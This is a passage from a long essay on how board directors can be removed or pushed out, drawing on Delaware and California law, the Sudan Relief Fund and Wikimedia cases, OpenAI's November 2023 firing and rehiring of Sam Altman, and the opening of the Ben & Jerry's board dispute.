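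The argument's weakness is that the certificate also contradicts the statute. Since 2010, Section 102(a)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, has required nonprofits without stock to have members. Before then, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Recent Changes in Delaware Law Governing Not for Profit Corporations* (2011), Delaware's Division of Corporations accepted that a nonprofit could choose to have none. OpenAI adopted its certificate five years after the change.

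Under the statute, a corporation that fails to have members still exists, and its otherwise valid acts still stand. If neither the certificate nor the bylaws say who the members are, the people entitled to elect the board count as the members. On a self-perpetuating board, those people are the directors. A court would therefore probably treat OpenAI's directors as its members whether it upheld Article II of the bylaws or struck it down. The reasoning is slightly circular if the court strikes Article II down, since the bylaws give the right to elect directors to "the members," but it is hard to see who else a court could choose.

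The clause may have been meant only to show that OpenAI had no outside members of the kind a club or professional society has. Even so, a removed director could sue over it, and a lawsuit over who controls the board can be damaging even if the director loses.

### The votes needed on boards of six and four

A written consent needs as many signatures as the action would need votes at a meeting where every member attended and voted. That is four signatures on a board of six and three on a board of four. The director facing removal remains a member until the consent takes effect, so counts toward the total. If that director refuses to sign, all three of the others on a board of four must sign.

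Removal appears to be easier at a meeting. More than half the directors in office make a quorum, and a majority of those present can decide ordinary business. With six directors, the smallest quorum is four, so three votes would carry a motion. With four directors, the smallest quorum is three, so two votes would be enough.

Those lower numbers do not apply to removals. The bylaws make an exception wherever Delaware law requires a larger vote, as it does here. Glasscock quotes the nonprofit version of section 141(k), which requires a majority of all the memberships entitled to vote. A certificate of incorporation could change that requirement, but OpenAI's did not. At a meeting with a bare quorum, everyone present would have to vote for the removal.

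| | Board of six | Board of four |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures to remove a director by written consent | 4 | 3 |
| Smallest quorum for a meeting | 4 | 3 |
| Votes to pass ordinary business with a bare quorum | 3 | 2 |
| Votes to remove a director at a meeting | 4 | 3 |

### How a small faction can win by moving first

The lower count for ordinary business still matters because it is enough to elect a director. Suppose six directors are split three against three and a seventh seat is empty, so neither side can remove anyone. One side calls a meeting, and only one of its opponents attends. The first side elects an ally to the empty seat by three votes to one. The ally joins the board immediately, so that side now has four of seven votes and can remove all three opponents by written consent.

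The faction would have failed if all three opponents had attended, because the vote would have been tied, or if all three had stayed away, because there would have been no quorum. Either side could have tried the same tactic, so the side that plans for it first has the advantage.

A minority of directors can take control of a board with the help of temporary allies, even if every removal needs majority approval. For example, two directors on a board of six could persuade two undecided colleagues to sign a consent removing the other two. Three signatures would then be enough to remove a member of the four-person board, so the pair and one of the undecided directors could remove the other. With three members left, the pair could remove their last ally with their own two signatures and become the only directors.

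Few boards would let things go that far, but each removal makes the next one easier because it eliminates a likely opposing vote. Removed directors also cannot vote to reverse the decision. If one of the undecided directors regrets the first removal the next day, the two people who would have voted to undo it are no longer on the board.

Removing directors can also make it easier to dismiss executives. A six-member board can dismiss an officer without a meeting only if all six directors sign, so one ally of the officer can make a meeting necessary by refusing. If four directors first remove the other two, they become the whole board and can dismiss the officer without a meeting if all four sign.

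A director may lose his seat even if the opposing faction made a procedural mistake in its hurry, such as electing an ally improperly. At the Sudan Relief Fund, the director who had lost his seat argued that three of the other directors had never been validly elected. Glasscock held that even if this was true, they were "de facto" directors, people who serve under a flawed election that nobody has yet overturned. Courts can unseat such directors, but they generally let stand what the board has already done with their votes, because otherwise one bad election could put years of decisions in doubt.

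### California's rule for nonprofits without members

Under section 5222 of California's Corporations Code, if a nonprofit public benefit corporation has no members, a majority of the directors then in office can remove a fellow director without cause. The directors do not have to be made members to have this power. A board of six needs four votes and a board of four needs three, the same numbers as under OpenAI's bylaws.

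California's directors, by contrast, must decide on removal as a board, either at a meeting or with every director's written consent. A majority cannot remove a colleague by collecting signatures without that colleague's knowledge. Directors must normally receive notice of a special meeting, although the notice does not have to state the meeting's purpose. The director facing removal can attend, answer the complaint and try to change votes.

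A chance to speak to the other directors before they decide may matter more than it seems. If four directors on a board of six favor removal, the director keeps the seat by persuading one of them to reconsider. Under OpenAI's bylaws, those four could have signed the removal before the director had any chance to speak to them.

### What a self-perpetuating board lacks

Under both OpenAI's bylaws and California's statute, a majority of the directors on a self-perpetuating board can remove any director without giving a reason, but people outside the board have no such power.

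*OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that investors could not vote out OpenAI's directors, even though Microsoft had put $13 billion into the business. However, the other directors had just removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Employees, donors and the public had no vote, so an outsider could remove a director only through a lawsuit.

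A good board can use peer removal to get rid of one bad director. Peer removal doesn't work against a bad majority, which can use it to remove the directors who object.

It would be difficult to accidentally create a Delaware nonprofit whose directors nobody could vote out. If the founding documents name no members, the law treats the people who elect the directors as members, and section 141(k) lets a majority of them remove a director. The founders would have to write a certificate that opts out of section 141(k) without providing another way to remove directors. They might do this to protect the mission from internal purges, but it would also protect a director who stopped attending meetings.

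### Wikimedia's removal of James Heilman

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reserves some board seats for people whom volunteer editors have backed in a vote. In 2015 the editors' choices included James Heilman, a Canadian emergency physician and longtime contributor of medical articles. On December 28, the board removed him by eight votes to two. Heilman and Dariusz Jemielniak, another trustee chosen by the editors, cast the two votes against.

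The foundation is a Florida corporation, and its bylaws allowed a majority of the trustees in office to remove a trustee with or without cause. Under Florida law, a board can remove directors it elected or appointed, but only members can remove directors whom the members elected. The foundation legally had no members. The editors' vote produced candidates for the board to appoint, so Heilman counted as the board's appointee and the board could remove him, although many editors thought they had elected him.

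The decision caused an uproar among editors. Trustees cited a loss of trust but gave few details. Heilman said he had pressed for more openness about a planned search project and its funding. The board gave his seat to María Sefidari, who had finished just behind the winners in the 2015 vote. The foundation's executive director, Lila Tretikov, resigned in February 2016 after a wider staff revolt, partly over the search project.

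In 2017 the editors voted for Heilman again, and he returned to the board, but this took about a year and a half, and the argument over the search project had ended by then. An outside vote on who joins a board gives a dissenting director limited protection if the other directors can remove that person between elections. Similarly, ICANN's bylaws let 12 of its 16 directors remove a colleague whom the community chose.

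### The case for letting peers decide

Fellow directors can remove a director quickly. Under OpenAI's bylaws, four directors could do it in an afternoon. ICANN's process for removing one director can last ten weeks or more, and a director who is leaking confidential test results could do a lot of harm in that time.

Fellow directors also see things that outsiders do not, such as who reads the board papers, who misses meetings and who has an undisclosed interest in a decision. Outside voters depend on what others choose to tell them, and in *Dalby v. Kastner* the stockholders were misled.

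Directors can see problems with a colleague that donors who know him only from fundraising letters cannot judge, as happened at the Sudan Relief Fund. Its chairman was Macram Max Gassis, a Catholic bishop internationally known for helping people in Sudan's Nuba Mountains. The charity carried his name, and he was the person donors recognized. According to Glasscock, the other directors said that he took little interest in running the charity, spent donors' money extravagantly when he traveled, and asked them to fund projects that other charities might already have paid for. They were most alarmed when one of his allies on the board said that the remaining money should go to Gassis personally when he retired.

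### The case against

Bishop Gassis described the same events as a purge. He said his colleagues had plotted against him since 2010 because he objected to their spending money outside the Nuba Mountains, the region he believed the charity existed to help. The directors replied that the region could not absorb all the money they had raised, and about 90% of it still went to projects he chose. They had also asked donors in a survey, without telling him, whether they would keep giving if he left.

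Glasscock accepted the directors' account that disagreements over policy and personality had driven the removal, and he rejected the bishop's claim that it was retaliation for asking to inspect the charity's records. Disagreement was enough because a bylaw allowed removal without cause. Even if the bishop had been right about the mission, the removal would probably have stood unless he could show harm to the charity or a personal benefit to the people who voted against him.

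That test gives dissent only narrow protection. Following an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision, Glasscock held that a charity's directors owe their duties to the charity and its beneficiaries, not to a fellow director as such. A director removed for asking awkward questions therefore has no personal claim to fair treatment. The bishop also lost the right to challenge who else was on the board, because after his removal he was no longer a director or a member.

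The power to remove directors can have an effect even if it is never used. Suppose two of six directors want to delay a profitable AI model because of its safety tests, and the other four want to release it. The four can already win the vote, so the power to remove the two mainly gives them a way to stop the questions. Knowing this, the two may save their objections for a more important decision, and then do the same the next time.

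The argument for letting directors remove a colleague is strongest when the complaint is about conduct that outsiders cannot see, such as neglect or dishonesty. If the dispute is over what the mission requires, the majority is judging its own critics, which makes the argument much weaker.

### Why a two-thirds rule may not help

On small boards, the obvious compromise of requiring a two-thirds vote often makes removal no harder than a simple majority rule does. Both rules require four votes on a board of six and three on a board of four.

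| Directors | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

On a board of six, a three-quarters rule prevents the removal of a director who has one ally. It also lets two directors who are both neglecting their duties protect each other. On a board of three, the rule means that no director can be removed without their own vote.

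The Sudan Relief Fund required a two-thirds vote to remove a director, and its board majority reached that threshold in stages. In 2010 the board had seven members, so a removal needed five votes. Bishop Gassis had two allies, Nina Shea and David Forte, which left the other side with four votes. But the bylaws also called for annual elections, which the board had neglected for years and which a simple majority could decide. The board resumed them in 2011, and Shea lost her seat by four votes to three. Two new directors joined, and in 2012 Forte lost his seat by five votes to three. Neither vote would have been enough to remove a director under the two-thirds rule.

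The protection had already failed in the two annual elections, and by August 2013 the bishop had no reliable ally left. The board first elected its executive director, Neil Corkery, as an eighth director. It then voted six to one to remove the bishop, who cast the opposing vote, with one director abstaining. The vote would have passed without Corkery, because five of seven is also more than two-thirds.

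A two-thirds rule for removal therefore needs a matching rule for re-election, or terms long enough that a majority cannot wait a few months for one to expire. It also needs protection from amendment. A simple majority of the directors could change the fund's bylaws, and Glasscock pointed out that the board had always been able to repeal the clause naming the bishop as chairman that way. Nothing he described would have stopped the board from repealing the two-thirds rule too.

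In Delaware, the rule for removing directors should be in the certificate of incorporation. The fund could put its two-thirds rule in a bylaw because its certificate had made section 141(k) inapplicable. OpenAI's certificate had not, so a bylaw requiring a larger vote would have been open to the same objection as the Nutrisystem bylaw that Glasscock later struck down. A ban on removal by written consent, which would guarantee the director a meeting, also belongs in the certificate.

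Another approach is to set the threshold according to who chose the director. Under the bylaws of the Open Source Endowment Foundation, the board can remove, with or without cause, a director it elected, but it needs a two-thirds vote to remove one elected by the members. The members can also remove directors they elected. Any director who misses three meetings in a row loses the seat automatically, without a board vote.

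## How OpenAI's directors left in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board, although nobody outside the board could vote to remove them. Much of the detail here comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

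### How four votes became enough

The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when several directors left in quick succession. The board shrank from nine directors at the start of 2023 to six, which reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director from five to four.

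Altman's side had also considered removing directors. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Brockman testified that he had also backed Toner's removal, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. Brockman had also wanted D'Angelo off the board, or at least out of some decisions, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

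Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been three votes to remove Toner, one short of the four needed. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), the court heard that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that this director denied saying so. The director was a woman, so she must have been McCauley, the only other woman on the board, and her vote would have been the fourth.

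By November Sutskever was working with Toner and the other two independent directors. At their request he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he wrote another criticizing Brockman. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent that memo only to the three independent directors, in an email designed to disappear, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

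### What the four directors signed

On November 16 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night and Altman at noon the next day, then immediately published the news. Altman testified that he called this "a terrible way to execute it", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The directors answered that it was too late to stop.

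Brockman lost his seat on the board as well as the chair, though OpenAI's announcement did not say so directly. OpenAI (2023) stated that Altman would leave the board and that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but keeping his job at the company. Its list of directors named only the other four. Brockman testified that the board told him in an eight-minute call that it had removed him as a director, without giving a reason, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. A few hours later, he resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. The law firm Foley & Lardner mistakenly describes him as having resigned as chairman in solidarity with Altman.

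The bylaws may explain why the directors removed Brockman from the board even though they wanted to keep him as an executive. Under the version filed in 2017, four signatures were enough to remove Altman and Brockman from the board without warning, but dismissing an officer without a meeting required every director's signature. If Brockman had stayed on the board, he could have refused to sign and forced a meeting, and Altman would have known about it in advance.

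That order is an inference, though it fits both the signed document and the secrecy. The document Field describes dealt with Altman's job, not with the two seats, and the members may have amended the bylaws after 2017. If the four signed the dismissal first, Altman could have argued that it was invalid, but he was chief executive again before that mattered.

Because the bylaws allowed removal without cause, the directors did not have to prove anything against either man. Their public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner testified that a pattern of behavior, rather than any single act, led to the firing, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge's live coverage. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. The directors also complained that Altman had not been open about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund.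 "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

Altman disputed this account. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, according to GeekWire. GeekWire also reported his acknowledgment that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. He testified that he had held the startup fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also said he felt bad about the misunderstandings with the board.

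The directors' decision is harder to defend for how they made it than for their right to make it. Toner testified that the board gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to give his side, did not pull their personnel files, and did not seek views from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Sutskever had relied on Murati's account of several incidents and said it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the other people involved. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

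### Why nobody could vote the four out

OpenAI's nonprofit now had four directors, who were also its only members. Removing a director required three signatures, so any one of that director's colleagues could block the removal by refusing to sign.

Then Sutskever changed sides. On Monday, November 20, he publicly expressed regret and signed an employees' letter calling on the board, including himself, to resign (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). He was now one director against three, and he needed two of the others to remove anyone. The other three had enough votes to remove him and could also have filled the two empty seats with people who agreed with them, but they did neither.

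Microsoft could not replace OpenAI's directors. It had "zero voting rights", as Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified, but it did have a contractual veto over some decisions. GeekWire cites a 2019 OpenAI memo under which Microsoft could block changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its investors, and any merger or dissolution.

### What moved the directors instead

The directors had chosen Murati to run the company. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she soon supported his return. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said she backed his return because her complaints had been about management, OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and the board had not followed a process people could trust.

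Other executives also turned against the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, they gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if the directors did neither. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

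More than 750 employees, over 90% of the staff, signed the letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Murati's name came first. The signatories threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to a new Microsoft subsidiary. Not all of them signed to show confidence in Altman. According to a news report reposted by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

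Employees also had money at stake. They were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. People who quit a startup normally give up the shares they have not yet earned. Microsoft's offer removed much of that cost, which made the employees' threat to leave much more believable than most strike threats. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and on Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unearned shares would cost about $25 billion.

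Nadella testified that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to a competitor would have been worse. He had said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power and sold products built on its models. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, testified that the remark sounded to her like complete control. Nadella said he had been reassuring people who had asked whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

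Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. Some took legal advice about suing the board. Their case would have been difficult because the directors owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the investors' returns, but even a weak lawsuit can be long and expensive for the defendants.

According to Fortune (2023), Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI also warned her that firing Altman might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties a director owes the organization, if she did not resign immediately. She answered that the mission came first.

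Sutskever recalled a meeting in which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. The law required the directors to serve the mission but did not specify whether that meant the company had to survive.

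The board also discussed merging with Anthropic as a way out, with Dario Amodei taking over as OpenAI's chief executive. Toner testified that this was worth considering "among our set of difficult options". Sutskever opposed it and said the other directors were much more supportive. He remembered a call that weekend with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The Amodeis were excited but raised practical obstacles, he said, and the talks ended almost immediately. Microsoft's veto over mergers might have been another obstacle if the talks had gone further.

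### The bargaining over the new board

The directors were talking to Altman by Saturday morning. He testified that he was still angry and expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make", but was willing to come back on certain conditions. On Sunday evening he texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration" that Altman and Nadella had already rejected. He also offered to walk away if that would help.

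Early on Monday Murati told Altman that things looked "very bad" and that the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why they had said all weekend that they wanted him back. When he asked about sending the board the employees' letter, she replied that it would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit. She wrote that they did not want Altman's "hand on agi", or artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI was trying to build. If Murati read the directors correctly, they were prepared to accept enormous damage to the company. She may have been wrong, or they may have been bluffing, but they were still negotiating on Tuesday, after the letter and after Sutskever had changed sides.

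The exhibits show Tuesday's talks mainly from Altman's side, through his texts with Microsoft. At one point he was hopeful about a board of five. He later proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, who would stay; Bret Taylor, a technology executive; and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would handle an investigation into the firing.

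Microsoft vetted candidates for OpenAI's board even though it had no right to appoint a director. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, replied with the title phrase when Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, came up. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He also said that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions.

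Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to Larry Summers, whom he considered smart but too mercurial, and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman thought the terms were unfair, but he told Microsoft he would accept Summers to save the company. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return and the new board.

Altman and Microsoft could make it very unpleasant for the directors to stay, but the board was self-perpetuating, so only the existing directors could legally elect Taylor and Summers to replace them. They had to do it before they left, or leave behind a director who would. If all four had resigned without doing either, the nonprofit would have had no directors and no members, and somebody would probably have had to ask a court to appoint a board.

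### The directors' explanations for resigning

The testimony is more detailed about why the directors fired Altman than about why they left. Sutskever confirmed to Musk's lawyer that the board had eventually agreed to resign and restore Altman. The lawyer asked why, but the published transcript omits the answer. The closest thing to an answer in the transcript is Sutskever's belief that destroying OpenAI would not serve its mission. He denied having worried about losing his stake in the company, and his lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth.

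McCauley, who resigned, testified that she had joined the board believing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors. After the board fired Altman, she and other directors heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony helps explain why the board lost the staff's support, though she did not testify that anyone forced her out.

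Toner rejected the idea that the directors had simply surrendered. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said people inside OpenAI had heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed, and that neither happened. In the same interview, which Fortune (2024) covered, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, so she was not a neutral judge of how much he had conceded.

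Altman told the jury that he had watched years of his work "be destroyed" and had been tempted to take an easier and more lucrative job at Microsoft. He said he returned because he cared about the mission and the people. OpenAI's lawyers tried to present the old board as inexperienced and too close to Anthropic, asking Sutskever about Toner's article, the merger talks, and how often she and McCauley came to the office. Nadella called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation for it.

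Musk's 2024 complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, accused Microsoft and Altman of forcing a majority of the directors to resign so that they could install compliant allies. The *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* also asked the court to strip Altman and Brockman of their positions. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict therefore did not decide whether anyone had wrongfully pushed the directors out.

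### The WilmerHale review and Altman's return to the board

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on March 8, 2024, but no full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust. According to the summary, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors or the people it did business with. Fortune noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Toner had also said that the firing was about trust and not AI safety. But she and McCauley also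 testified that they could not oversee a company whose chief executive kept them poorly informed, and in that sense their complaint did bear on safety.

Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. Altman regained his board seat less than four months after losing it. Brockman did not regain his, although Fortune reported at the time that he would. Three women, including Desmond-Hellmann, also joined the board. A board of seven needs four votes to remove a director, so D'Angelo, the only remaining director who had voted to remove Altman, would have needed the votes of three of his new colleagues to remove him again.

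Zilis testified that she was worried by the directors' departure, and most of all by her belief that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She had a connection to the plaintiff, but her complaint about disclosure does not depend on it. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but by then he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

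### Whether the power was empty or the directors traded it

One could easily argue that the board's power was empty. The directors removed Altman in the way the bylaws allowed, and within a week most of them had left and he was running the company again. Microsoft had no votes on the board, yet its executives discussed by text message which directors would be acceptable. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked him about this, he replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

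The board still had some power, since Altman had to bargain to return. He could not reinstate himself or take back his seat. He accepted an investigation into his conduct and a board that included one of the people who had fired him and another whom Microsoft's president considered a danger to his future. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that protects its chief executive from dismissal, which would have been unnecessary if everyone thought the board's power was worthless.

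The directors do seem to have traded their seats for terms they valued. What happened to those terms shows how much they got.

| Term | What happened afterward |
|---|---|
| D'Angelo stays on the board | He was still a director in 2026 |
| Taylor and Summers join | Taylor became chair; Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein |
| Altman returns without a board seat | The new board gave him one in March 2024 |
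| Someone investigates the firing | WilmerHale did, and OpenAI published a summary |

Once the departing directors resigned, they had no more say over the nonprofit than any outsider, so they could not enforce the trade. The new board could return Altman to his seat, decide how much of the investigation to publish, and choose every later director. Even D'Angelo's place was insecure, because the other two directors, Taylor and Summers, could have removed him with two signatures. To bind their successors, the old directors would have needed to put the terms in the certificate of incorporation or give an outside body the power to enforce them. Either would have been hard to arrange in a few days with most of the staff threatening to leave.

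The directors might have won better terms, or kept their seats, if they had prepared differently. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". If the board had tested the evidence, secured Murati's public support and prepared an explanation for the staff, it might have kept enough of them to run the company. But each additional person it consulted would have made a leak to Altman more likely, and he had been only one vote short of removing Toner. Better preparation also would not have changed the employees' interest in the share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire them.

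## Other ways to empty a seat without a removal vote

People who want a director gone may lack the votes for removal, or a contract may forbid them to use the votes they have. They can instead press the director to resign, or change the rules about who may serve, often without the director's agreement. The OpenAI directors who left in November 2023 resigned, although nobody outside the board could have voted them out. The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's lost all its independent directors after its owner introduced new eligibility rules.

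### Resignation, now or in advance

Under section 141(b) of the Delaware statute, a director can resign at any time by giving the corporation written or electronic notice. A resignation made under pressure is normally still valid. A director who resigns to avoid bad publicity, for example, would probably have to prove something close to duress to get the seat back.

Larry Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on November 19, 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. Two days earlier, he had said he was "deeply ashamed" and would withdraw from public roles. According to The Decoder's *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI's board after release of emails*, it was unclear at first whether this included his OpenAI seat.

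The board played a small part, at least in public. Its statement, quoted in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* (Hutchinson, 2025), said the directors respected Summers's decision to resign and thanked him for his contributions. The press reported no vote. If the removal clauses filed in 2017 still applied, a majority of the directors could have removed him without giving a reason, and he may have known that they would. But he was already giving up his public roles, which is enough to explain the resignation without pressure from the board.

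A resignation can also take effect on a future date or when a specified event happens, so a company can obtain a director's signed resignation before any dispute arises. ICANN's directors sign such resignations before they take their seats. Delaware's statute expressly lets a director make a resignation irrevocable if it takes effect when the director fails to win a specified vote for re-election. Many public companies collect resignations of this second kind because a director with no opponent can otherwise win with very few votes.

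The statute does not expressly extend that permission to other events. A director who had promised in a letter to resign whenever a parent company asked might try to withdraw the letter before the parent asked. If the resignation instead depended on a vote of the other directors of a stock company, a court could also see the letter as a way around the rule that directors cannot remove each other.

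### Routes that do not need the director's agreement

In Delaware, directors whose terms have ended stay in office until someone elects their successors or they leave, so the end of a term does not by itself empty a seat. Directors who expect to lose an election may not stand again, as happened with several at Novo Nordisk in 2025 after a dispute with the foundation that controls the drugmaker.

A new eligibility rule can work faster, and a neutrally worded rule can still affect only one person. In *Kim v. FemtoMetrix*, which Goodwin (2025) summarizes, a voting agreement let an investor appoint one director. An amendment then barred "Conflicted Directors" from the board, and the only director it removed was that investor's appointee. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld the amendment in August 2025 because it applied to every stockholder in the same way, reasoning that equal application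 "is not the same as equal effect." An investor who relies on a right to appoint a director therefore needs to know who can change the eligibility rules.

Enlarging the board leaves the director in place but can leave the director outvoted. It requires the power to set the number of seats and to fill the new ones. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), an investor asked Atlas's stockholders to expand its board from seven seats to fifteen, the most the charter allowed, and elect eight new directors. The eight could have outvoted all seven incumbents, whose staggered terms protected them from removal without cause. The incumbents quickly added two seats and filled them, leaving room for only six newcomers. Chancellor Allen set the two appointments aside because the board had made them mainly to stop stockholders from electing a majority.

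Shrinking a board, by contrast, does not end anyone's term, so the smaller size takes effect only as directors leave and nobody replaces them.

| Route | Director's agreement | What other people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation under pressure | Needed at the time | Persuade or threaten the director |
| Advance resignation | Needed when the director signs | Bring about the event named in the letter |
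| Letting a term lapse | Not needed | Elect a successor |
| New eligibility rule | Not needed, unless a contract requires it | Amend the charter, bylaws or voting agreement |
| Enlarging the board | Not needed | Add seats and fill them with opponents |

### Who could appoint and remove Ben & Jerry's directors

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 through a US subsidiary, Conopco. The merger agreement gave the Ben & Jerry's board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity, and Conopco primary responsibility for finances and operations. Co-founder Ben Cohen later filed the agreement in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

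The agreement fixed the board at eleven seats. Seven were for independent "Class I" directors, who were initially existing directors and people they chose. A company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two directors, and Conopco chose one, known as the Class U director. The last seat went to the chief executive, whom Conopco appointed after consulting a committee of the board.

Directors served one-year terms. Each year, a majority of the directors in each class named that class's candidates, and Conopco, the only shareholder, had to elect them. Conopco also had to remove a director if a majority of that director's class asked in writing. It promised not to remove anyone without such a request, except its own Class U director or a chief executive whose employment had ended.

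The Class I directors were therefore self-perpetuating in practice, but Conopco cast the votes. Their protection was Conopco's contractual promise about how it would vote its shares. They held no special class of stock that would have let them elect and remove directors themselves, so if Conopco broke its promise, somebody would have to sue.

The contract ruled out most of the other methods. Conopco could not let a Class I director's term lapse if the class wanted to keep that director, and it could not add seats to a board fixed at eleven. The same agreement had allowed the board to be enlarged during the takeover. Once Unilever had bought shares in its initial offer, its acquisition company could claim a temporary majority and choose whether Ben & Jerry's would create it by adding seats or obtaining resignations. On a board of eight, that would have taken nine new seats or five resignations.

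The agreement was less complete about eligibility. It barred any "Ineligible Director" from election, but according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support* (2026), the term covered only people who were on the board at the time of the sale and obstructed it, for example by refusing to sell their shares or publicly disparaging the deal. The definition set no limit on length of service, and the section on the board did not specify whether the owner could add other conditions in the bylaws.

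### The new rules of December 2025

Anuradha Mittal joined the board in 2007 and became chair in 2018, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Under her leadership, the independent directors clashed with Unilever over public statements about Gaza and Donald Trump. In November 2024 they sued the company, accusing it of censoring the brand.

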